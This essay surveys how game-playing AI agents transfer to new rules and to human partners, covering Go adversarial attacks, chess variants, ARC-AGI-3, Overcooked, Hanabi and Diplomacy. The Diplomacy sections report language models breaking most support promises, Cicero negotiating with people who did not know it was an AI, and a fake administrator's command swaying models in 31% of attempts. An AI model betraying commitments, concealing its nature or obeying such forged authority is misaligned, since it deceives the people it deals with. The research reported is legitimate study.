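OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) explains that the match used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out items that let a player control several units at once. Under the same restrictions, the agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. This is strong evidence that it was robust to new human opponents, but the games didn't test how it would perform with the other 100 heroes.

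While OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, the publisher kept updating the game and OpenAI kept expanding the version the agent played. About every two weeks over ten months, engineers modified the network to fit the latest changes and then continued training. Skill carried over from one version to the next, so the team didn't have to start again each time. The agent also got an enormous amount of further practice, so this was not zero-shot transfer.

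AlphaStar won its first ten games against two StarCraft II professionals without a loss, but all were on one map, with both sides playing the same one of the game's three races. The agent could also see all visible parts of the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera. DeepMind then built a version that used a camera, and it lost to one of the same professionals in January 2019. That version had trained for only seven days, so the camera may not fully explain the loss. By October, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players with all three races while using a camera, but DeepMind had trained a separate network for each race.

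### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

A game can also change when a new opponent arrives, even if the rules stay the same. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and kept whatever worked. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it lost to human amateurs.

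The winning method is simple enough for a person to learn. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, used the method without a computer's help and won 14 of 15 games.

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent, so these losses prove that KataGo, which trained by self-play, had not reached one. It had become very good against the opponent it met in training, itself, which never tried the ring.

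Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against such attacks: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against them. One such attacker won 91% of its games against a KataGo network that had been trained on positions from the ring attack. If a company or a government relied on a game-trained strategist, its rivals would have a strong incentive to look for similar weaknesses. They would probably find this harder than the researchers did, because they could seldom play millions of practice games against the system.

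### Chess with other rules

Tomašev, Paquet and Kramnik (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, studied nine chess variants, each differing from ordinary chess by a small rule change. AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch. The piece values estimated from the trained versions differed between variants, so even a small rule change can affect how much a piece is worth.

Gu and Yuan, in *EngineLab* (2026), measured how far good strategy shifts between seven variants. They built simple agents from combinations of 11 strategic features, made them play each other in tournaments, and calculated how much each feature contributed. Their measure, the Banzhaf power index, comes from the study of voting. For feature i among n features, its standard form is

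βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ_S [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every combination of the other features and v is the result of an agent with that combination. As an invented example with two features, suppose that agents win 40% of their games with neither, 60% if they value material (having more pieces), 50% if they protect the king, and 64% with both. Material adds 20 points without king protection and 14 with it, so its index is 17. A negative index means that agents do worse with the feature.

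In *EngineLab*, 6 of the 11 features changed sign across the variants, so a habit that wins games under one set of rules can lose them under another. The top-ranked feature differed in 5 of the 7 variants. Gu and Yuan also tested all 42 ordered pairs of variants, starting learners in one with what had worked in the other. This helped when the two variants had a similar structure. But learners reliably did worse than if they had started from scratch when what they carried over came from a variant with an inverted objective, such as losing chess, where players try to get rid of their pieces.

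The agents were not strong players. According to tianyi-gu's code repository for *EngineLab*, they use handcrafted features and no neural network. The study therefore measures how much the right strategy changes when the rules do, but does not show how well a strong agent would cope. Gu and Yuan also asked GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model that is far behind current ones, to predict the feature rankings from descriptions of the rules. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect and 0 is chance.

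When a game's rules change, a neural network can still choose legal moves without playing well. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes a network with 270 million parameters trained on ordinary chess. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data, and found good moves in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search through possible continuations. A later study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, also found that a network of this size kept to the rules in unfamiliar configurations, which is much easier than finding good moves.

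Language models have a related difficulty with atomic chess, in which every capture sets off an explosion that removes the neighbouring pieces. Co and Konuganti's *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* uses 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a terrible blunder under atomic rules. In these positions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two leading models of early 2026, lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their chance of winning under atomic rules as under ordinary rules. More reasoning reduced the problem.

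*Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* reports that, in the most common serious failure, the models applied the new rule correctly in their reasoning but then chose a move that this reasoning had ruled out. Habits from standard chess sometimes overrode correct reasoning. The positions were deliberately chosen as worst cases, so the ratios exaggerate how badly the models would do in a typical atomic game.

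### Reusing play against familiar opponents

If the rules stay fixed and only the mix of opponents changes, an agent can reuse more of what it has learned. *Strategic Knowledge Transfer* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2023) describes a way to do this. The agent first learns a separate response to each opponent policy, then combines those responses when it faces an opponent who might be playing any of those policies.

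Suppose an opponent attacks a town from the left or from the right, and a defender can guard either side or the centre. This invented table gives the value of each defence:

| Defence | Attack from left | Attack from right | Average if equally likely | Average if left is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard left | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Guard right | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Guard centre | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

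An agent trained against the first attacker guards left, and one trained against the second guards right. Mixing these two policies would never produce the best answer to an even mixture of attackers, which is to guard the centre. The information is there, but only in the values the agents learned for the moves they rejected. Smith and colleagues began by transferring policies directly, ran into practical limits and turned to values. Their method, Q-Mixing, computes

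Q(o, a) = Σⱼ bⱼ Qⱼ(o, a)

where Qⱼ is the value learned for action a against opponent j when the agent observes o, and bⱼ is the agent's current belief that it is facing that opponent. The agent can update its beliefs during play, so it moves from the centre to the left as evidence for the first attacker accumulates. The formula is an approximation, because each stored value assumes that the agent will play on as if it knew its opponent.

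In experiments on small general-sum grid games, Smith and colleagues used this idea in two ways to avoid relearning responses from scratch, and both reduced the total computation needed to solve a game. The methods were designed for new mixtures of opponents already encountered, not for entirely new ones. The table has no column for a new opponent, such as an attacker who comes by river. KataGo lost to this kind of unfamiliar opponent, and a firm entering a new market would meet many.

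### Training on millions of games

The obvious way to prepare an agent for new rules is to train it on so many games that a new one is no longer strange. DeepMind tried this in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world, and described the results in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A program generated each task by combining a landscape with movable objects, a goal for each player, and a choice of other players. Goals combined simple relations, such as holding a purple cube or keeping a yellow pyramid out of an opponent's sight. Training favoured tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent.

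The last generation of agents trained on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind tested them on games it had excluded from training, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on every test task that people could solve. That is a low standard, but agents trained on one game had often failed to meet it in a slightly altered version of that game.

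AdA, from DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023), had to learn during the test. Its tasks contained hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. For example, the goal might be to hold a yellow cube when none existed, so AdA had to discover that a black pyramid and a purple sphere turned into a yellow cube on contact. Other combinations might destroy an object it needed. AdA got several attempts at each task. It kept its memory when the world reset between attempts, and its parameters stayed fixed throughout.

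Training rewarded the agent for its results over all the attempts, so using an early attempt to learn the rules could improve its overall score. This is the strategy of the two-lever player with memory, applied to a vast range of tasks. On hand-designed tasks kept out of training, AdA improved within a few minutes, about as quickly as human players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, the team's paper, reports that the agent adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and more varied training tasks.

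AdA's new tasks still came from the same generator of objects and rules for what happens when they touch. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, plays commercial video games made by different studios. It sees the screen, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions in ordinary language. It is built on a version of Gemini, Google's language model, so it draws on knowledge from text and pictures as well as from play.

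Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in two games absent from its training, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft. SIMA 2 completed more tasks than its predecessor in both. It could also follow instructions in worlds that another model, Genie 3, had generated from a picture or a line of text. In new games it improved through its own play, with Gemini setting the tasks and judging the attempts. Google DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 struggled with long, multi-step tasks and that its memory covered only a short stretch of recent play. Most of its tasks, such as finding or building something, required little strategy against an opponent.

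### ARC-AGI-3 and the end of an old failure

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a benchmark that tests whether an agent can work out both the rules and the goal of a wholly unfamiliar game, which none of the tests above did. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, has up to seven kinds of action including an undo, and receives no instructions. The games avoid words, numbers and any resemblance to existing games, and players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept private 110 harder ones with largely different mechanics.

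Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished completely. This is the basis for its claim that humans can solve every game. The score rewards learning from little experience. If the human reference player needs h actions to finish a level and an AI system needs a actions, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, capped slightly above 1. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a system that finished only the first four levels, taking twice as many actions as the human on each, would score 17%.

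In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Evaluators stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions on a level as a human, but finishing a level at that limit would still have earned 4%. Slow play alone therefore could not explain such low scores, and the models must have left nearly all levels unfinished.

Researchers disagreed about the reason. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game by itself and 97.1% with a Duke University harness (software that passes information to the model and stores its notes). On another game it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that the models could perceive the grids well enough, and that harnesses tuned to known games didn't help with new ones.

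*DiG-bench* (2026), by contrast, converted five of the public games to text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although a preview version of the same model had scored only 0.40% on the official test. The conversion lost some of the spatial logic, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. Even so, a model that could not learn new rules would have failed in text as well. Difficulty with grids therefore seems to have hidden a good deal of the model's ability.

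Memory limits also hid some of the models' ability. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 with settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history instead of losing it. GPT-5.6 then solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, gives results for two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

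| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 79% or 81.2% | probably 97.7% |

The October and November figures for the standard setup come mainly from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2, while the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for the same model without naming the setup, but that figure is consistent with the adapted setup.

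The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. The harness gives the model a better memory, which human players already have, but no hints about the games. Without it, the same model scored 62.7%, while the best score six months earlier was 0.50%.

With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's launch-day report. Constantin notes that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics, so the exact figure may have changed. The model kept notes in its own compact shorthand, recording each game's rules, the positions of objects and the planned order of moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game, including one that modelled the guards' patrols in a maze.

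Language models no longer do badly at unfamiliar short puzzle games, though until recently it was reasonable to say they did. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* presents an argument by the games researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues that AI systems excel only at games they have been tuned for, and that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar ones. The networks that failed in Breakout and Procgen had been trained on only one game, so their failures are a poor guide to models with broad prior training. Togelius and colleagues also proposed a harder standard, learning any new video game in the tens of hours that a skilled person might need. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that, since people finish most of its games in minutes.

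How far the new scores count as transfer depends on what the models trained on. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate huge numbers of lookalike puzzles for training, and suggests that this may have happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC tests. Gemini 3 used those tests' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. If developers did the same for ARC-AGI-3, the models would still be adapting to new games when they played its private ones, but the games would be of a familiar kind, roughly as AdA's test tasks were for AdA.

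### From an unfamiliar game to an institution

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have fixed mechanics and closed goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. A guard on patrol in a game follows the same rule however often the player slips past, whereas a regulator who has been outwitted once may change the regulations. The games test exploration and planning but hardly test coalition-building, since no character in them can make or break a promise. They also could not reveal the weakness that the Go researchers exploited, because no opponent is looking for it.

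The ARC-AGI-3 games also avoid resembling earlier games, so a player has few old habits to overcome. Institutions such as a new employer or a foreign court usually look much like familiar ones but differ in a few rules that are easy to overlook, which makes them more like atomic chess than ARC-AGI-3. Newer models may well handle atomic chess better than those of early 2026 did, but a high ARC-AGI-3 score can't establish that.

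Players can also experiment in these games with little risk. A player who presses the wrong button can usually undo the move or restart the level, losing only a few actions. In business and negotiation, many mistakes are permanent. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas, which is different from learning among people who remember what the system did last time.

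## Coalitions and bargaining with people after training in self-play

Agents trained purely in self-play don't encounter people during training. OpenAI Five still beat the world champions at Dota 2, but similarly trained agents kept bumping into their human partners in a simple cooking game. The difference comes mostly from the structure of the games. There is a mathematical reason for skill from self-play to carry over to people when two sides have opposed interests, but it doesn't apply when players can gain by cooperating or when there are more than two of them.

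### Why two-player zero-sum skill carries over

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose a program plays this role and picks heads or tails with equal probability. If a person shows heads with probability q, the program's average result is

q(½ − ½) + (1 − q)(½ − ½) = 0

whatever q is. The program gets this result without knowing anything about people. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy of this kind. If V(x, y) is the program's average result when it plays x and its opponent plays y, then

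max over x of min over y of V(x, y) = min over y of max over x of V(x, y) = v

so some strategy earns at least v against every opponent. In a balanced game v is 0, which means that the program cannot lose on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that sound self-play methods converge on such a strategy in these games, even without human data.

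The guarantee prevents losses on average but doesn't ensure the best result. Against a person who shows heads 60% of the time, always showing heads would win 60% of rounds and lose 40%, for an average gain of 0.2 per round. The 50/50 strategy misses this gain, so its sim-to-real gap is 0.2 per round even though it can't lose on average.

In richer games, an opponent's mistakes often help a cautious program anyway. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a program chooses the branch that earns 3 points against perfect play, and gets 7 when the human opponent replies badly.

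Self-play usually only approximates the ideal strategy, as KataGo's defeats showed, but strategies learned this way can still work against people. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA, without human data, to play a two-player version of Diplomacy. Over 26 games against top players, who could practise against it beforehand, DORA averaged 87% of the available score, or 78% after a correction for luck. An opponent trained to exploit DORA scored 90.5% against it.

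### Two conventions and a majority vote

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both conventions are equilibria, and self-play will settle on one of them more or less by chance. The program then earns 1 in training and 0 in a country that drives on the other side. Choosing a side at random is safe, since it earns 0.5 on average with anyone, but that is only half of what cooperation could earn. More computing power doesn't help, because the side people use can't be worked out from the rules.

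Mistakes have the opposite effect when players share a reward. In Carroll and colleagues' cooperative example, the program chooses a branch that yields 8 points if its partner replies well. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

Adding a third player removes the guarantee, even when the players' interests remain opposed. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo divide 100 points by majority vote, and Ana and Ben agree to take 50 each. Cleo then offers Ben 60 and keeps 40, which leaves Ben and Cleo both better off. Ana responds by offering Cleo an even split. In any division, at least one player has points that the other two could vote to share between themselves, so a new majority can always overturn it.

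No player can guarantee more than 0, because the other two can always vote together and outvote them. A program that has learned always to side with Ben will do well when playing with copies of itself that have learned matching habits, but it may get nothing when a human plays Ben and prefers to side with Cleo.

Self-play can still work with more than two players if they have little reason to cooperate. It produced superhuman play in six-player poker, and *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this may be because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

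### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues studied the problem of conventions in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Both get 20 points per soup. One agent learned by self-play, another in a population of agents that trained together, and a third with a model of a human partner. To build the model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to predict a person's next action, a technique called behaviour cloning.

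Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data tended to act as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while its partner filled the bottom one.

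The human model gave a smaller advantage with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the other agents' habits and worked around them. If so, a human–AI team's score can overstate how well the agent's skill transfers, because the person may have adapted to the agent.

Recording people is expensive, so Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried variety instead. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and finished. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all 96, which no longer changed. The separate training runs supplied different conventions, and the earlier versions stood in for less skilled partners. The researchers call the method Fictitious Co-Play. In simulation, the earlier versions made a large difference:

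| Partner not met in training | Soups delivered after practice with all versions | Soups delivered after practice with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than agents that had been trained through self-play, alongside a population of other agents, or with a model of human play. People also preferred it as a partner.

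This is essentially domain randomization that varies partners instead of friction, and it has the same weakness as in robotics. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the person's plan and produced worthless mixtures of onions and tomatoes. Its practice partners varied in skill and convention, but all had learned to pursue the official score, so a person with another preference, like the third lever, was something the agent had never encountered in training.

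Researchers have since tried to prepare agents for a wider range of human behavior. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent called CoMeDi, which trains with partners whose conventions are made to be incompatible. With 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents to score above 3.25, the average for people paired with a human expert. The margin was barely statistically significant, and the comparison covers only one kitchen.

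*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes GAMMA, a method that generates new partners instead of collecting them. GAMMA trains a network to summarise each recorded game as a short list of numbers, z, which represents a partner's style. The network can also act in any style it is given, so new values of z produce partners that weren't in the recordings (a simple kind of simulated user). The cooperating agent then trains for the highest average score over many styles, as the robot hand did over many physical settings.

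In tests with people, GAMMA improved on earlier methods whether its data came from humans or from simulated agents. Contrary to earlier published results, Liang and colleagues also found human data highly effective, especially in a new, more complex kitchen. This is probably because a complex kitchen allows many more conventions, so a collection of self-play agents is less likely to include the ones people use. If that is right, the success of Fictitious Co-Play in small kitchens is weak evidence of how it would perform in larger organisations.

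### Private codes in Hanabi

Conventions matter even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that a partner's newest card was playable, whereas a person would take the hint as information about colour.

Suppose another pair of agents, trained separately, uses the same hint for the oldest card. Both pairs would play well, but an agent from one pair would misread a partner from the other. High scores in self-play therefore cannot show whether an agent can cooperate with a stranger. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) cite two 2021 Hanabi studies as evidence that self-play agents do poorly with people or human-like partners, even though Hanabi involves no free conversation.

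### Diplomacy without human data

Cooks and Hanabi players share one score, so they have no motive to betray each other. Diplomacy adds that motive. Much of the research uses a version without messages, in which players can signal their intentions only through their moves. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres, and anyone who gets 18 wins. If nobody does, a common scoring rule gives player i

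Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ²

where C is the number of centres a player holds. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%.

*No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DipNet, a network trained to imitate more than 150,000 human games, and a version of it trained further by self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), the extra training made DipNet stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated humans.

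DORA learned seven-player Diplomacy without human data. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in games that put one agent against six copies of another. One opponent was SearchBot, a strong earlier agent trained on human games.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
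| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human play, then trained by self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA got less than an equal share when playing among human-like players, but SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA, so weakness alone can't explain these results. The two DORA runs used the same method and rules, yet each did badly among copies of the other.

The rules of the game may explain this, because one unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. Two allies may do equally well whichever one attacks and whichever one supports, just as drivers may do equally well on either side of the road. But if both allies expect to attack, neither gets support. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably led the runs to different equilibria, none of which was the one people use.

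### Anchoring self-play to human habits

Imitating people gives an agent their conventions, but in complex games the result is usually weaker than expert human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined imitation with planning. Their method, piKL, assumes that each player wants a good result but pays a price for departing from human habits:

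maximise over π:  Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) log [ π(a) / τ(a) ]

Here τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, estimated from human games, and Q(a) is the expected value of that action. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as the two differ more. The number λ sets how heavily the formula penalizes this divergence.

To solve this, set the derivative for each action to zero while keeping the probabilities' total at 1. This gives log π(a) = log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ + a constant, and therefore

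π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp( Q(a)/λ )

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, so τ = (0.9, 0.1), but only the rarer action has any value, so Q = (0, 1). At λ = 1, the actions have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 × e ≈ 0.27, so the rarer action's probability is 0.27/1.17, or 23%. At λ = 0.2, its weight rises to 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8 and its probability to 94%. A very large λ would leave the probability near 10%, and a λ close to zero would raise it almost to 100%.

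The rule also solves the problem of the narrow road. If both sides are equally good, the exponential terms cancel and π equals τ, so the agent drives on the side people use. But the anchor can keep an agent from making useful discoveries, because an action that people never choose has τ = 0, and the agent will never choose it either, however good it is.

In Diplomacy, Q(a) depends on what everyone else will do, so the program recalculates all the players' policies until they stop changing much. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the useful values of λ are small. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor and predicted human moves about 6% better. Staying somewhat close to human play therefore made the agent stronger among human-like players.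 Jacob and colleagues also report a large improvement over pure imitation in Hanabi, with no loss in predicting human moves.

Bakhtin and colleagues built the anchor to human play into Diplodocus's self-play training. The simulated players drew different values of λ. Those with high values kept close to human habits, while those with low values departed from them for a better result. In actual games, the agent used a low λ for its own moves, so it could choose strong replies to players it modeled as behaving more or less like people.

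The researchers tested this in 200 games with 62 people, each game with one agent and six humans. The players knew that one of the seven was an agent, but not which. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the results were:

| Agent | Human data in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Anchor within self-play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Anchor within self-play, weaker on average | 26% | 3 |
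| BRBot | Trained to beat a model that imitates people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much less likely to be due to luck. Three experts reviewed games without knowing which agent was which, and all three chose a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

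The repair worked, but it required a large record of how the people the agent would face had played. For Diplomacy, there were records of more than 100,000 online games, all played under the same rules. Merger talks and coalition negotiations have no comparable record, and many take place in private.

### Cicero's conversations and its 40 games

Cicero added conversation to this approach. A planning program decides what to do, and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters turns the plan into messages. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a cycle that runs throughout each negotiation period:

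1. Predict every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, using a version of piKL whose anchor depends on the messages.
2. Choose Cicero's own moves as a good reply to those predictions.
3. For the player Cicero is about to write to, pick the moves that help Cicero most among those the player might plausibly make.
4. Give both sets of moves, which the researchers call the intent, to the language model, and have it write a matching message.
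5. Discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or give away damaging information.
6. Start again whenever a message goes out or comes in.

The language model learned from about 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. The researchers labelled each message with the moves it implied, so that the model would learn to write messages that fit a given plan. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

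In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes ending a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England refuses, Cicero attacks. When England asks it to abandon two important territories, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because leaving would expose it to attack. Cicero adjusts its prediction of what a player will do based on whether that player would benefit from breaking a promise, without using a separate lie detector.

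Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The site told users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were playing against an AI. One player afterwards voiced a suspicion that Cicero was an AI. This is strong evidence that a policy trained partly by self-play can negotiate with human strangers, at least when they think it is human.

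### Better tactics than persuasion

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* tried to separate the effect of Cicero's messages from that of its planning. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the researchers gave three players some ability to send messages and left the other four silent. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Playing France instead of mid-strength Russia added 2.8 centres.

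They then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled. Cicero also averaged more centres than people did with each of the seven powers, including 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves before negotiations began. They counted an attempt as successful when a player replaced a planned move with one that another player had suggested. Cicero's attempts to persuade people succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for people's attempts to persuade each other. The software that extracted these suggestions from ordinary English made some mistakes, but the mistakes would have to affect one group much more than the other to explain a twofold difference.

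These players knew that AI systems were present, and by the end of a game they could usually identify them. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of other people's, although Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. They also marked roughly 5% of their own messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with roughly 2% of their messages to other people (45 messages).

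Cicero's weak persuasion may thus reflect distrust of AI as well as poor arguments. This matters for transfer because Cicero's best-known result came from games in which people did not know they were playing an AI. The later games are probably a better guide to settings where law or custom requires an AI negotiator to identify itself, and they suggest that disclosure would weaken Cicero's diplomacy more than its planning.

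### Language models without Diplomacy training

Unlike DORA, a general-purpose language model has learned English and many human habits from text but has not practised the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets unmodified language models play the full game with messages. The software describes the board in text and lists the legal moves. All the players were AI models, most of them from 2025.

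For the main comparison, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did best. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

Instructions alone changed the results considerably. Models often didn't move their units, so the researchers wrote increasingly aggressive prompts. With the most aggressive one, Devstral-Small won 9 of 10 games as France, up from 3. The model therefore had ability that the plain prompt did not bring out, so a low score in such a test is weak evidence that a model lacks strategic skill.

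Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises in a smaller set of games with four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. Models mostly kept promises to stay neutral, but broke 60% to 78% of promises to support another player or join an attack. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign of strategic betrayal, but some of the broken promises may be mistakes, since support requires exactly matching orders and the models often got orders wrong. Another language model judged which promises had been broken, and its agreement with repeat judgements was only moderate.

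In another test, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all controlled by Mistral-Small. Lies changed a power's attitude in 11% of attempts, while a fake administrator's command to obey worked in 31%. Few human diplomats would fall for that command, so success against other models can come from tricks that do not work on people.

The study shows that models can promise, scheme and betray without any training on Diplomacy. It leaves open how these models would do against humans, and current models are much stronger than the ones it tested. Researchers have also trained language models on Diplomacy itself, but that work belongs with the research on other language models trained on games.

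### What a chatroom game leaves out

A Diplomacy game ends after a few hours, and players in Cicero's league could not see each other's usernames, so a player who betrayed an ally was not trusted less in the next game. Suppose that betraying an ally gains 3 points but loses 1 point of cooperation in every later round. Betrayal is then a net gain of 1 point if two rounds remain, but a net loss of 7 if ten remain. An agent that learned when to betray in short games would betray too readily in a business relationship that lasts for years.

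Cicero was particularly limited here because it chose messages for their effect on the current turn and did not model how they might change a relationship later. However, a lasting reputation might have helped it, since it kept its word more often than people did and they had no record of this.

Promises in Diplomacy are not binding, but many real agreements are enforceable. If Ana and Ben could sign a contract to split the 100 points evenly, a better offer from Cleo would come too late. Contracts may make real bargaining easier for an AI system because the system has less need to guess who will defect. But they also require other skills, such as foreseeing disputes and writing terms to cover them. In Diplomacy, Cicero could propose a troop movement, but it could not attach a penalty for failing to make it.

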